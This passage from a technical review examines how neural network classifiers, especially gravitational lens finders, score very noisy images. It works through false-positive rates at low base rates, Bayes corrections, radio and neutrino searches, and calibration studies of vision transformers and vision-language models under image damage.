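Both accounts concern networks trained with little or no added noise. How networks behave after training on very noisy images is a separate question. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks on correctly labelled but corrupted pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. In one version, they replaced each pixel with a random value with probability P. At P = 0.8, the training pictures were almost unreadable to people, yet the networks still classified about 70% or more of clean test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

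The researchers explain this with a calculation for infinitely wide networks that minimise squared error. At high noise levels, the part of the output that distinguishes the classes reduces to a comparison with class averages, or centroids. For two balanced classes, the comparison depends on

x · (average event image − average non-event image),

where x is the test image and the dot means multiplying matching pixels and adding up the products. The random parts of the training images largely cancel in the averages, and the faint part that images of one class share remains. This rule does not depend on the number of layers or the exact type of noise, although for some kinds of data and noise the comparison can come out reversed.

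The advantage of averaging can be large. By the paper's scaling law, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the output grows in proportion to

(1 − P)² × pixels per image × training images per class.

At P = 0.97, with 784 pixels, the first two factors multiply to about 0.7, so a single picture is nearly useless. Multiplying by 400 pictures per class gives about 280. The formula omits a constant, so these figures are useful only for comparison. In experiments with digits, the ratio grew almost exactly as the formula predicts when the researchers varied the number of pixels and pictures.

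Another test used additive Gaussian noise, mixing a share 1 − P of each standardised picture with a share P of noise. At P = 0.97, the noise is about 32 times as strong as the picture, similar to the highest noise level in the lens study. Wide networks trained on 4,000 pictures closely followed the centroid rule at high noise levels. When pixels were replaced instead, clear departures from the rule began when P fell below about 0.9.

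This result cannot explain Networks A and B, because their training did not include such noise. It does suggest what a lens finder might learn if trained only on very noisy images. With Network A's training set, the difference between the two average images would be a faint ring, because averaging blurs arcs at many angles into a ring. With Network B's set, the difference would also include the extra light of a large elliptical, so a bright elliptical without an arc could score highly.

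The results on digits may not apply to lenses, because the experiments used small greyscale pictures and no convolutional networks. Tahmassebpur and colleagues do expect the argument to extend to other designs with a similar infinite-width limit. Most of their tests also used clean pictures. When they damaged the test digits as well as the training digits, accuracy was highest for networks whose training noise roughly matched the test noise.

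### Control runs that separate the causes

A tester who finds confident rejection can look for its cause with a few extra runs. The first multiplies clean, standardised lens images by factors such as 2, 5, 10 and 30 without adding noise, which increases the magnitude of the pixel values but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. If the lens scores collapse, large pixel values alone are enough to cause rejection.

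The second run adds noise and then standardises the image again. If the rejection disappears and the multiplied clean lenses still score highly, neither size nor noise alone is enough to cause it. The averaged feature behaves this way, since its contribution shrinks from −6 to −0.2 when the noise level drops from 30 to 1. If the rejection persists, the cause is more likely to be the noise pattern, the loss of the arc or the biases.

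Images of pure noise, with no galaxy, help to distinguish these explanations. The tester can score them at the usual spread of 1 and again at a spread of 30, along with a blank image in which every standardised pixel is 0. A network that rejects the noise at a spread of 1 but not the blank image is responding to the noise pattern. If it rejects both, its biases may favour "no lens", but the blank image may also look like empty sky, which a network trained on faint survey sources could have learned to reject. With access to the network's layers, the tester can settle this by setting the features near the output to 0, as Kang and colleagues did, so that the output depends only on the remaining biases. Recording the size of those features at each noise level also shows whether they shrink, as reversion requires, or grow, as they did in the age estimator.

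Another useful test adds a noise pattern to one copy of an image and subtracts it from another. Suppose a clean image of a lens has log-odds of 8. If the noisy copies have log-odds of 48 and −32, the noise has moved them equally in opposite directions. A network that responds like this to most images will give scattered scores. If the copies instead have log-odds of −7 and −5, the noise has moved both in the same direction. The averaged feature would have this effect because a ReLU followed by averaging gives almost the same result for a noise pattern and its negative.

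The table shows the event scores to expect in Network B if one cause acts alone.

| Run | Input size is the cause | Biases are the cause | Resemblance to non-lenses is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lenses multiplied by 30 | Near 0 | High | High |
| Noisy lenses, standardised again | Not near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Pure noise with a spread of 1 | Not near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Late features set to 0 | Not near 0 | Near 0 | Not near 0 |
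| Noisy lenses, after retraining with only ellipticals as non-lenses | Near 0 if not standardised again | Depends on the new hard examples | Not near 0 |

The last run swaps the non-lenses and is the only one that requires new training. The tester trains several networks of Network B's design on Network A's non-lenses, and several of Network A's design on Network B's. A third training set, with random survey sources that match the large ellipticals in brightness and background noise, would test the grain explanation directly because grain would no longer distinguish the classes. If networks trained on this set stop rejecting noisy lenses, the cue was probably grain or brightness. If they still reject them, the cue is more likely to be the shapes of the spirals, mergers and stars.

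## What each response means for false positives when events are rare

How many false positives noisy images add to a search for rare events depends on the classifier's response to noise and on the threshold.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a search scores N images and a share π of them contain the event. With completeness c, the search keeps cπN events. With false-positive rate f, it also keeps f(1 − π)N non-events. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

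precision = cπ / (cπ + f(1 − π)).

The ratio of true to false candidates has a simpler form:

true / false = (c / f) × π / (1 − π).

The share of candidates that are real lenses depends on how common lenses are and on c/f, the ratio of the classifier's completeness to its false-positive rate. If one galaxy in 1,000 is a lens, c/f must be about 1,000 for half the candidates to be lenses. At a completeness of 80%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.08%.

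The formula can also give the false-positive rate from the precision of an inspected list. Jacobs and colleagues mention that up to one in five of the galaxies their networks scored highest were probable or definite lenses. At that upper figure, there were four false candidates for each true one. If the completeness was 80% and one source in 10,000 was a lens, the false-positive rate was about 0.03%.

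Lenses with two or three background galaxies at different distances are much rarer than ordinary lenses. Jacobs and his co-authors estimate that they make up between one in a million and one in a billion sources. At one in a million, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.08% and a completeness of 80% would produce a thousand false candidates for every true one.

### A million galaxies, a tenth of them unreadable

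In a hypothetical search of 1,000,000 galaxies, 1,000 are lenses, and 10% of both the lenses and the other galaxies have images too noisy to judge. The noisy images then include 100 lenses and 99,900 other galaxies, which leaves 900 lenses and 899,100 other galaxies in the clear images.

Suppose that in the clear part the classifier finds 95% of lenses at a threshold of 0.5, with a false-positive rate of 1%, and 80% at a threshold of 0.99, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The lower threshold then gives 855 lenses and 8,991 false positives, and the higher one gives 720 lenses and 899 false positives.

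For the noisy part, we can use the known-pattern model at ten times the clean noise level. Its ideal detector represents the uncertain response. Its fixed detector, which gives about 38% of noisy non-events a score above 0.99, represents the scattered response. For confident rejection, we assume that every noisy image scores near 0, and for confident acceptance, near 1.

| Response in the noisy part | False positives at 0.5 | False positives at 0.99 | Lenses kept at 0.5 | Lenses kept at 0.99 |
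|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 42,000 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Scattered | 42,000 | 38,000 | 58 | 53 |
| Confident rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident acceptance | 99,900 | 99,900 | 100 | 100 |

The uncertain and scattered responses give the same result at a threshold of 0.5 because the two detectors' log-odds always have the same sign. For the uncertain response, small changes in the scores could greatly change the figure of 42,000, since the scores lie close to the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would reject every noisy image if the network scored them all at 0.49, but would keep every one if it scored them all at 0.51.

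Adding the clear part gives the list that astronomers would have to inspect.

| Response in the noisy part | Candidates at 0.5 | Precision | Candidates at 0.99 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 51,900 | 1.8% | 1,620 | 44% |
| Scattered | 51,900 | 1.8% | 39,600 | 2.0% |
| Confident rejection | 9,850 | 8.7% | 1,620 | 44% |
| Confident acceptance | 109,800 | 0.9% | 101,600 | 0.8% |

At a threshold of 0.5, uncertain scores make the list about five times as long as confident rejection does. At 0.99, the two lists are identical. The difference disappears well before 0.99. The ideal detector gives about 11,000 noisy non-lenses a score above 0.6, about 1,000 a score above 0.7 and only about 12 a score above 0.8. Scattered scores add a large number of false positives to the list at both 0.5 and 0.99.

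The scattered and accepting classifiers keep some noisy lenses, but these lenses are of little use. At a threshold of 0.99, the scattered response adds 53 lenses among about 38,000 noisy candidates, or about one in 700, which is barely better than picking noisy galaxies at random. An inspector could not recognise those lenses anyway, because noise hides their arcs.

Even moderate scatter can add many false positives. At a threshold of 0.99, the clear part contributes 899, and the noisy part contributes as many if only 0.9% of its non-lenses score above it. A mean score of 0.5 with long error bars is consistent with none of the noisy non-lenses scoring that high, or with tens of thousands doing so.

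### The 2021 inference at different thresholds

Jacobs and his co-authors expected Network B to give fewer false positives than Network A in noisy images. In the worked example, it does so at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.99, it does so only if Network A's scores were scattered, because uncertain scores fall below 0.99 and are rejected anyway.

Their own search started at a threshold of 0.99 and then lowered it, which would have increased the advantage of confident rejection. Given the high scatter they report for Network A, confident rejection could also have had an advantage at 0.99.

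Another result in the study weakly supports the inference. Network A stayed accurate on faint lenses in a set of simulations with synthetic elliptical galaxies, but the authors suspected that a network trained only on ellipticals makes assumptions that would fail on the more varied and noisier sources of a real survey. If so, Network A would produce extra false positives among faint sources, but unfamiliar galaxies as well as noise would cause them.

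The loss of completeness that the authors expected from Network B also depends on the threshold. Once noise has hidden the arcs, uncertain scores and confident rejections both fall below a threshold of 0.99, so the lenses are lost either way. The extra loss from confident rejection is among moderately noisy lenses, which still show part of an arc. If Network B's scores for these fall sooner than Network A's, Network B loses lenses that an inspector could have recognised.

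### Correcting scores for a low base rate

A classifier trained on equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses gives scores suited to a population that is half lenses. Bayes' rule converts them to the base rate of the sky. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds of a lens = likelihood ratio × π / (1 − π),

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among lenses than among non-lenses. On a balanced set, π/(1 − π) is 1, so a calibrated score p gives the likelihood ratio directly as p/(1 − p). The corrected score p′ for a base rate π therefore satisfies

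p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × π / (1 − π).

The correction shifts every image's log-odds by the same amount, which is −6.9 for a base rate of 0.001. A score of 0.5 has odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 1/999, giving a corrected score of 0.001. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, which fall to 99/999, giving a corrected score of about 0.09.

| Score after balanced training | Corrected, 1 lens in 1,000 | Corrected, 1 lens in 10,000 |
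|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00002 | 0.000002 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The 9% applies to images that score exactly 0.99. A list of all images above 0.99 has higher precision, since many of them score much closer to 1.

A truly uncertain score of 0.5 on the balanced scale becomes 0.001 after the correction. This is the base rate, which is the calibrated score for an empty picture, and any sensible threshold would reject it. Network A's drift to 0.5 on the balanced scale would therefore be the correct response if its individual scores followed its mean. A score of 0.02 for the same empty picture is too low after correction, because it amounts to counting the noise as evidence against a lens by a factor of 49. That error does no harm in a search, since both scores lead to rejection.

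The correction subtracts 6.9 from the fixed detector's log-odds. This lowers the average for noisy non-events from −8 to about −15 but leaves the standard deviation at 40, so about 31% of these images still have a corrected score above 0.99. In the search of a million galaxies, the correction reduces the number of false positives from 38,000 to about 31,000.

To repair the scores, the tester would first have to divide the log-odds by 100, because noise has made them 100 times too large, and then subtract 6.9. For an image with log-odds of 20, the division would give 0.2, a score of 0.55, and the subtraction would then lower the score to 0.0012. Without the division, the corrected score would be 0.999998.

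The correction is valid only if the scores are calibrated at the image's noise level, not just over the whole test set. Suppose 90% of the images in a balanced test set are clear and have perfectly calibrated scores, and the fixed detector scores the other 10% at ten times the noise. The expected calibration error is about 0.41 on the noisy images but only about 0.04 over the whole set, which many teams would accept.

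The correction also assumes that the training set and the sky differ only in the proportion of lenses. Network A's scores distinguish lenses from plain ellipticals, and lowering the base rate does not make them valid for spirals. The base rate among noisy images may also differ from the rate in the whole survey, because noise affects faint and distant galaxies most.

### Measuring the rate on images without events

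A tester can measure the false-positive rate directly instead of relying on calibration. The simplest way is to score images that certainly contain no event and count how many pass the threshold. For a lens finder, useful test images include pure noise, which shows how the network responds to noise alone, and ordinary galaxies with added noise, which resemble what a search would contain.

The number of images limits what a clean result can prove. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for a small f gives

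f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If n trials produce no false positives, the false-positive rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. For the 99,900 noisy non-lenses in the worked search, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy non-lenses tested, none above the threshold | Upper limit on the rate | Most false positives expected in the noisy part |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
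| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

About 330 clean results are enough to show that noise at most doubles the 899 false positives from the clear part. Repeated noise draws of the same galaxy do not count as independent trials.

A tester can also choose the false-positive rate first and then find the threshold that gives it. Lai and colleagues did this for a network that removes noise from simulated radio signals. They masked the pulse in each recording and joined pieces of the remaining noise into full-length recordings with no signal. They set separate thresholds for the raw and the cleaned recordings, so that in each case one signal-free recording in 1,000 produced a false detection, and then applied these thresholds to recordings with pulses. At the same false-positive rate, the cleaned recordings gave more detections than the raw ones, with the largest gain for weak pulses.

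A threshold set this way on noisy images can remove the scattered classifier's many false positives, but it cannot recover information that noise has destroyed. To keep only 0.1% of noisy non-events, the ideal detector needs a threshold of about 0.76. The fixed detector needs log-odds of about 116, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round to a score of exactly 1. At those thresholds, both detectors keep the same images and find only 0.4% of the noisy events. The method requires the saved log-odds and a separate threshold for each noise level.

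For this reason the tester should report results in bins of S/N. A search's overall false-positive rate is the average of the bins' rates, weighted by each bin's share of the images. Suppose 70% of the images are clear, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, 20% are moderately noisy, with a rate of 0.3%, and 10% are very noisy, with a rate of 5%. The overall rate is then about 0.6%, and 84% of the false positives come from the very noisy images. A test set with different proportions would give a misleading average.

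Morpheus, the pixel classifier that Hausen and Robertson first presented in 2019, has a correct class for noise, unlike a two-class lens finder. That class, "background", is one of five, and Morpheus learned it from the empty sky in its training images. Its developers report that it resists false detections and attribute this to its use of the shapes of real sources.

### Radio pulses from air showers

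The most complete measurement of this kind comes from a search for radio pulses rather than images. A cosmic ray that hits the atmosphere produces a shower of particles, which emits a short radio pulse. *Identification and Denoising of Radio Signals from Cosmic-Ray Air Showers* (Abbasi, Ackermann and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks used to find these pulses in recordings from three antennas that are part of the IceCube observatory at the South Pole. One network classifies each recording, and the other removes its noise.

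The researchers trained each antenna's classifier on about 165,000 simulated pulses added to real background noise, and on as many recordings of background alone. The antennas recorded this background at regular intervals, whether or not a shower had arrived. The software scaled each recording to between −1 and 1, so extra noise made a pulse relatively smaller without enlarging the network's inputs.

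On test recordings, the classifier's false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 2.2% overall and below 5% at every S/N. It found more than 80% of pulses with an S/N above 40. These S/N values are not comparable with those for lenses, because the team squares the ratio of the highest peak to the typical noise. Recordings with no pulse have an average S/N of about 14 by this definition.

Abbasi and colleagues do not give a single true-positive rate because it would depend on how many undetectable pulses the test included. Every shower emits some radio waves, but most pulses are too weak to detect. A lens finder's completeness likewise falls if the test set includes more lenses with invisible arcs.

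For the real search, the team required a combination of classifier score and pulse height that rejected 95% of background recordings at each antenna. All three antennas had to pass, and the direction calculated from the pulses had to be within 7 degrees of the direction measured by IceTop, a separate array of particle detectors. For comparison, they ran a conventional search that filtered the recordings and applied a cut on S/N, also set to reject 95% of background.

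| | Networks | S/N cut |
|---|---|---|
| Background recordings tested | 336,070 | 336,070 |
| Passed at all three antennas | 8 | 321 |
| Shower recordings searched | 227,613 | 227,613 |
| Passed at all three antennas | 608 | 341 |
| Also agreed in direction | 554 | 111 |
| Expected false positives among these | 0.08 | 3.7 |

The last row is calculated from the others. The S/N cut passed 321 of 336,070 background recordings, which scales to about 217 in 227,613 shower recordings. On average, 1.7% of IceTop's showers lay within 7 degrees of the direction calculated from such a background recording, which leaves 3.7 of the 217. The same calculation gives 0.08 for the networks, but that estimate rests on only eight recordings, so statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of about 0.03 to 0.15.

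The networks found five times as many showers as the conventional method and let through far less noise, but the comparison may not have been even. The paper describes the conventional cut in one place as rejecting 95% of background in each of an antenna's two channels, and in another as rejecting 95% per antenna. If the cut applied to each channel and either channel could pass, nearly 10% of background would pass at each antenna. With independent noise, about 310 recordings would then pass at all three antennas, close to the observed 321, whereas a 5% pass rate per antenna would give about 42. The researchers attribute the conventional method's false positives to noise shared between antennas, but a looser cut could explain most of them. The networks' eight false positives would still be well below 42.

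Eight may also be too low a number, because the network may have trained on some of the background recordings used to count its false positives. Those recordings come from the same 106 days as the training noise.

The direction check also tests the noise-only estimate. For the S/N cut, the estimate predicts that about 214 noise events should fail the check, and 230 candidates did. For the networks, it predicts about 5, but 54 failed. The extra failures probably come from showers with a real pulse at one or two antennas and a noise peak at another, which recordings of pure noise cannot reproduce. Similarly, noise in a lens search can distort a real feature, such as a faint companion galaxy, until it looks like an arc. Testing on noise alone would miss such false positives, so the noisy ordinary galaxies are needed too.

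Abbasi and colleagues also report that training on simulated background was not good enough, probably because real noise is more complicated. The real noise even varied between the three antennas. For the same reason, a false-positive rate measured on artificial Gaussian noise may be lower than the rate on real noise.

### Neutrinos and a base rate near zero

The base rate is much lower at the Radio Neutrino Observatory in Greenland, which uses antennas to search for radio pulses from neutrinos that strike the ice sheet. *Offline Neutrino Filtering using a Convolutional Neural Network-Based Algorithm* (Camphyn, 2025) reports that the detector triggers about once a second but is expected to detect only a handful of neutrinos in five years. Most of the other triggers are thermal noise from the ice and the electronics.

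Camphyn's network sorts recordings into noise and noisy neutrino signals. The noise examples are real triggers, and the signal examples are simulated pulses added to recordings made at regular intervals. At a threshold of 0.9, the false-positive rate is 0.3%. The network recognises noise well but performs very poorly on weak signals.

Five years at one trigger a second produces about 158 million recordings. A false-positive rate of 0.3% would leave about 470,000 noise events, or roughly 95,000 for each of five neutrinos. That is far too many for a final selection, but the network is meant to reduce the data to a size that slower analysis can handle, and a 300-fold reduction is useful for that.

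For half of the candidates to be neutrinos, the false-positive rate would have to be about 3 in 100 million. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low would take about 100 million noise recordings, or three years of data, with no false positives. A search for events this rare needs independent evidence, such as the direction check at the South Pole, because no practical test of the classifier alone could establish its precision.

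### Uncertainty estimates in a search for transients

One way to keep noisy images from becoming candidates is to have the classifier estimate its own uncertainty and set aside doubtful cases. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues tested this on their classifier of transients (new or changing objects). They trained it on 51,550 artificial supernovae inserted into real images and 43,607 ordinary detections, which they labelled as image faults even though a few were real transients.

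The method trains two networks together and runs each many times with randomly chosen units switched off. It uses the average of the results as the score and their spread as the uncertainty. On 4,820 detections that the researchers had classified by hand, its expected calibration error was 0.038, compared with 0.063 for a single ordinary network.

The uncertainty rose only weakly as S/N fell. Their rank correlation was between −0.24 and −0.30 for the four methods tested, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Most of the relation came from real transients that the network had classified correctly, and it was much weaker among the misclassified detections that a filter would need to catch. A noisy image fault with a high score and a low uncertainty would still become a candidate.

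The test set also contained few of the hardest images. The researchers removed measurements with an S/N below 5 and kept only objects detected on at least six nights, so they could judge the classes reliably. The calibration results therefore do not show whether scores remain trustworthy for the noisiest detections.

The effect of rarity showed when the team applied the classifier to a whole survey field. On the test set, it rejected 95.1% of image faults and, after a majority vote over each object's detections, classified 304 of 306 objects correctly. In the full field of 3,856,539 objects, it flagged 269,968 (7%) as transients using the same vote. Most had appeared on only one night. Requiring at least five nights of observation reduced the number to 1,770.

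A rough calculation suggests why. About 2.96 million of the objects were detected only once, so their vote consisted of one score. If nearly all of these were image faults and the classifier wrongly accepted 4.9% of them, as it did on the test set, they would produce about 145,000 false transients, over half of all those flagged. Repeated observations removed far more doubtful candidates than a better-calibrated score could have. Most lens searches cannot use repeated observations this way, because a survey usually combines its exposures into one image per galaxy.

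### How many real false positives come from noise

In the example search, with a threshold of 0.99, noisy images cause none of the false positives if the classifier is uncertain about them or confidently rejects them, but about 98% if its scores are scattered. The causes of false positives in real searches can therefore indicate which case is closer to the truth.

In the 2019 lens search, astronomers attributed about 10% of the top-scoring false positives to low S/N. Under the assumptions of the worked search, that share would mean about 100 noisy false positives, or 0.1% of the noisy non-lenses, far below the 38% in the scattered case. But each image needed the top score from both networks, one of each kind, so the network that confidently rejects noise could have removed the other's mistakes. The 10% therefore doesn't show how Network A's counterpart would have performed alone.

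Objects that resemble lenses are the more familiar problem. In *AgileLens*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a search of the first Euclid data, where they expect about 760 lenses among some 30 million sources, or one in 39,000. They note that classifiers often confuse lenses with interacting galaxies and ring galaxies. They used typical lookalikes from their first network to help assemble a set of non-lenses with a balanced mix of shapes, and retrained the classifier over three rounds.

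They then inspected the 4,000 highest-ranked images and graded 441 as likely lenses, a precision of about 11%. The top 20,000 contained 740 of the 905 candidates already known in these data. Inspecting a fixed number of top-ranked images removes the need to choose a threshold or correct the scores, but it does not protect against scattered scores, because noisy galaxies would take places from lenses if even a small share of them scored near 1.

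Xu and colleagues reduced that risk before any images reached the classifier. Their software discarded point sources and faint galaxies, then filtered out images dominated by noise or artefacts. This amounts to confident rejection by a separate program, whatever the network's response would have been. The false positives left in their list therefore cannot show how the network would have scored the discarded images. In a search without such a filter, noise could account for a much larger share of the false positives.

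## Whether the result holds for other image damage and newer models

A classifier's response to white Gaussian noise is a poor guide to its response to other damage. Kang and colleagues tested two lens finders and an age estimator, and all three responded differently to blur than to noise. Studies of newer models also find that the response depends on the type of damage. Many report only accuracy, which cannot distinguish an uncertain classifier from a confidently wrong one, so the few that also recorded confidence are the most useful for comparison.

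### Noise, blur and compression in the same models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, then leading models that newer ones have since replaced. They asked each model 36 easy and 29 hard questions about photographs and had it state its confidence in each answer. They also asked 13 counting questions. They repeated the questions with Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression at five severities, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

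On the easy questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while stated confidence hardly moved. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose most under noise, especially for Claude and Gemini, and only slightly under blur and compression. On the hard questions, ECE rose clearly under all three kinds of damage. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. At the second noise level, it answered, again with 95% confidence, that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

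Refusals may explain part of the difference between noise and blur. The models often recognised heavy blur and declined to answer, but they were less likely to recognise noise, and sometimes took a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting. (The paper is inconsistent here, since according to a later passage GPT-4 Vision detected Gaussian noise but not other damage.) The researchers left refusals out of both accuracy and calibration, which can greatly improve both measures. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 60 right, so that its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. If it instead refuses 30 of the 40 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest is 60/70, or 86%, and the gap shrinks to 4 points. A two-class lens finder cannot refuse, so its results cannot improve in this way.

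The same severity level also does not mean the same loss of information for each type of damage. Borszukovszki and colleagues describe their JPEG compression as milder than the other two. It would be fairer to compare confidence at noise and blur levels that lower accuracy by the same amount, but with only 36 or 29 questions per condition, a single answer shifts accuracy by about 3 points.

### False rejection in noisy CIFAR-10 images

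Giving the true class a score close to 0 is the many-class equivalent of confidently rejecting an event. In *Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks*, Hartmann (2018) measured how often this happens. The study turned each small photograph in CIFAR-10 into a sequence of 51 frames, each with fresh noise and a small random shift. It compared an ordinary convolutional network, which scores each frame separately, with a recurrent network, whose layers carry information forward from earlier frames.

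Hartmann pooled the scores for all ten classes, treated the lowest fifth as rejections, and counted how many of these belonged to the true class. Guessing would give 10%, because one score in ten belongs to the true class. At an S/N of 1/4, the rates at the end of the sequence were:

| Method | Share of rejections that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one frame at a time | 0.39% |
| Ordinary network, frames combined with Bayes' rule | 0.17% |
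| Recurrent network | 0.022% |

Each image has two rejected scores on average, so at the first rate the network rejected the true class for about 0.8% of images.

At an S/N of 4, combining frames improved accuracy but also produced more false rejections as the sequence went on. Hartmann suggests that the scores were slightly biased against the true class in every frame, and that multiplying them compounded the bias. A search that multiplied scores from several exposures of the same galaxy would run the same risk.

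The lowest scores were also far too low. At an S/N of 1/4, the lowest 2% of the recurrent network's scores averaged 4 in a billion, but the class was present in about 8 of every 100,000 of those cases. Ten million such rejections would include almost no mistakes if the scores were right, but about 800 at the measured frequency. A gap of 0.00008 would barely change the ECE, so a tester who wants to know how many events a search misses should compare low scores with frequencies on a logarithmic scale.

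These false-rejection rates are compatible with Network B's behaviour. Hartmann trained both networks on noisy frames, with S/N values from 64 down to 1/8, and normalised each sequence after adding the noise, so the training data already included similar grain and pixel values of similar size. The images also still contained plenty of information. Each has 3,072 values, so if the S/N compares standard deviations, a ratio of 1/4 per value is √3,072 / 4, or about 14, for the whole image.

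Later calibration studies, including the ones below on vision transformers and vision-language models, mostly measure a model's confidence in the answer it chose. This can show whether the model is overconfident, but not how close to 0 it scored the true class.

### Vision transformers and large pretrained encoders

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and calculates how the patches relate to one another, instead of sliding small filters across it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks, including the convolutional ResNet-50 and an early vision transformer, with the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. It used ImageNet photographs with 19 types of damage at five severities.

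As the damage increased, both older and newer networks became less accurate, but ECE rose for the older ones and fell for the newer ones. The newer networks had been underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, for example, was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the early transformer. Damage lowered accuracy faster than confidence, which at first brought the two closer together. Suppose a network is 86% accurate with a mean confidence of 77%. If damage reduces these to 70% and 69%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 1, although the network makes more errors. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) rises from −9 to −1, which shows that further damage could make the network overconfident.

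The pattern did not hold on a new task. When Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the designs on photographs of skin lesions and damaged the test images in 15 ways, ECE rose with the error rate for all four, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. These figures average over all types of damage, so they do not isolate the effect of noise. The team concludes that the newer networks' behaviour on ImageNet came from training on vast numbers of similar images rather than from their design. A lens finder built on one of these networks would therefore need its own noise test.

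The largest comparison that does isolate Gaussian noise measured only accuracy. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 pretrained models and ranked them by accuracy before and after adding noise. They conclude that larger patches make vision transformers more robust, because models with larger patches rose further in the ranking. The accuracies give weaker support:

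| Two otherwise matching transformers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches of 16 pixels | 79.2% | 62.2% | 375 |
| Patches of 32 pixels | 74.9% | 58.4% | 506 |

The model with larger patches lost almost as much accuracy and was still worse on noisy images. It rose more places in the ranking partly because it started lower.

The evidence on pooling, the step that summarises neighbouring values, is better because Kim and colleagues trained the networks themselves. Replacing maximum with average pooling in the first stage of a ResNet-50 raised its test accuracy on five collections of noisy images by 0.7 to 15.8 percentage points. The largest of four values of pure noise averages about 1.03 times the noise level, whereas their mean averages 0. Maximum pooling can therefore push features in the same direction for every noisy image, as the ReLU did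 in the averaged-feature example. Kim and colleagues did not record scores, so their study does not show whether average pooling would also prevent confident rejection.

Whether transformers withstand damage better than convolutional networks depends on what a study measures. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the outputs of six encoders from the CLIP and DINOv2 families moved under nine types of image damage, including noise, compression and changes in contrast. Among CLIP encoders of similar size, the transformers' outputs moved less than the ResNets' for every type of damage. By contrast, *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) found that transformers lost accuracy fastest as blur increased in 40-pixel-wide images of single cells, although they remained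 the most accurate networks.

### Stated and internal confidence in small vision-language models

Ferdous (2026), *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared two kinds of confidence in models with about two billion parameters, small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how confident it is. Internal confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Commercial models often withhold these probabilities, so the study used two openly available models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Each model was shown 100 photographs of food and had to pick the correct name for each from four options. The photographs were either clean or damaged in one of six ways, at one of three severities.

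The table gives Qwen2-VL's results for clean images and for the strongest level of each of five types of damage. Error detection is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Image damage | Accuracy | Error detection, stated confidence | Error detection, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
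| None | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| JPEG compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light with noise | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen2-VL's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Internal confidence was much better than stated confidence at picking out errors in most conditions, but some comparisons rest on very few errors. The first row, for clean photographs, depends on one wrong answer out of 100. The rows for blur, shrinking and glare are stronger evidence, with 7 to 13 errors each.

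In severe low light, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, while stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and internal confidence by 0.06. SmolVLM's accuracy also fell in this condition, from 0.97 to 0.42. Ferdous simulated low light by multiplying the pixel values by 0.15 and adding Gaussian noise. The darkening alone cuts the contrast almost sevenfold, so even modest noise then gives a low S/N. Because the test combined the two changes, it cannot show how much of the failure was due to noise. Glare, which only brightened the images, did far less harm.

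Temperature scaling, a common way to repair calibration, made it worse in severe low light. The method divides a model's log-odds by a number T, chosen on labelled images, so a T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. Ferdous chose T on clean images and got 0.5, which doubles the log-odds. This reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756.

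Judging from the stated figures, the correction probably increased the error in low light because the model was underconfident on clean images and overconfident on dark ones. On clean images, its confidence was about 0.90 and its accuracy was 0.99, so doubling the log-odds raises confidence to 0.988, which is almost exactly right. In low light, the same change raises confidence from 0.87 to 0.978, when accuracy is only 0.22. Ferdous explains that rescaling a nearly constant signal cannot add information, which is true but does not account for the larger error.

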